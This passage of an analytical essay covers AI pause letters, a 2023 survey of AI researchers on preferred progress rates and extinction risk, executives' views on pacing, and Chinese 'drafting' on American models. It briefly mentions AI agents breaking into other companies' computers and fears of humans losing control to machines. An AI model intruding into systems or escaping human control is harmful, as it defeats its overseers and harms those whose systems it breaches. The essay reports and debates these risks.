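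The essay's most widely quoted passages concern losing control to machines, whereas the advertisement was about losing to China. A person can hold both fears, and Wang had already co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which warned about runaway AI research. His commercial position has also changed. Romero thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that other companies will struggle to catch up. In a later post, quoted by ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang praised Mark Zuckerberg's call for companies to use most of their compute for serving users rather than for self-improvement. Such a rule would suit Meta, which has billions of users. Wang may well be sincere, but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he does not say whether Meta is on the "default path" he wants the industry to leave.

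### What letters and surveys can measure

The number of signatures on a letter does not show how many people saw it and declined to sign. The share of the workforce that 1,134 people represent is also hard to estimate, because it depends on who is included. Google alone employs more than 100,000 people, most of whom do not work on frontier AI. Once a chief executive has signed, some employees may sign because it is safe or expected.

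Signing a call for a pause is also a poor guide to how someone will act. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio were among the first 1,100 signatories, according to ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*. Musk founded the AI company xAI the same year.

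Surveys can include researchers who would never sign a letter. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues, 2024). It asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of answers |
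|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more researchers wanted faster AI progress than wanted slower progress. Yet between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Survey respondents had to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally, so about two-thirds of these researchers did not want a slowdown even if neither China nor anyone else could use it to overtake America. However, only about 15 percent of the people invited took part, and they answered before AI agents had broken into other companies' computers. Opinion has probably shifted towards caution since then, but the letter does not measure by how much, because its signatories work at a few companies and chose to sign.

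### Has the argument moved to China?

The heads of the leading American AI companies disagree less than they once did. In 2023 Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense, but he, Altman, Musk and Hassabis now all accept the idea of pacing. They have not settled how much to slow down, or whether to do so if China does not. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first.

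ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether China would keep advancing at the same speed if the United States slowed down. Chinese companies learn from American models, published methods and leaked ideas, which the article calls "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States but would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. If American companies held each finished model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the true gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

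If this is right, someone who wants America to stay ahead can still support an American slowdown without waiting for Beijing. The estimate is uncertain because ideas also spread through conversations and spying, which delaying a release would not stop. Chinese companies might also do more of the original work Liang wants if they had less to copy.

People who want to pace AI and those who want to stop it also disagree about more than China. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he expects great benefits from AI and believes that companies can build it safely. In late November critics accused Anthropic of planning to hand power over to AI systems, a dispute that does not depend on China. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that he thinks Anthropic has no real plan, and reports that Amodei answered the critics at length. Mowshowitz had earlier asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause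 that included every relevant party. If Amodei would refuse even then, an agreement with Beijing might satisfy Coxon but would not satisfy Tegmark.
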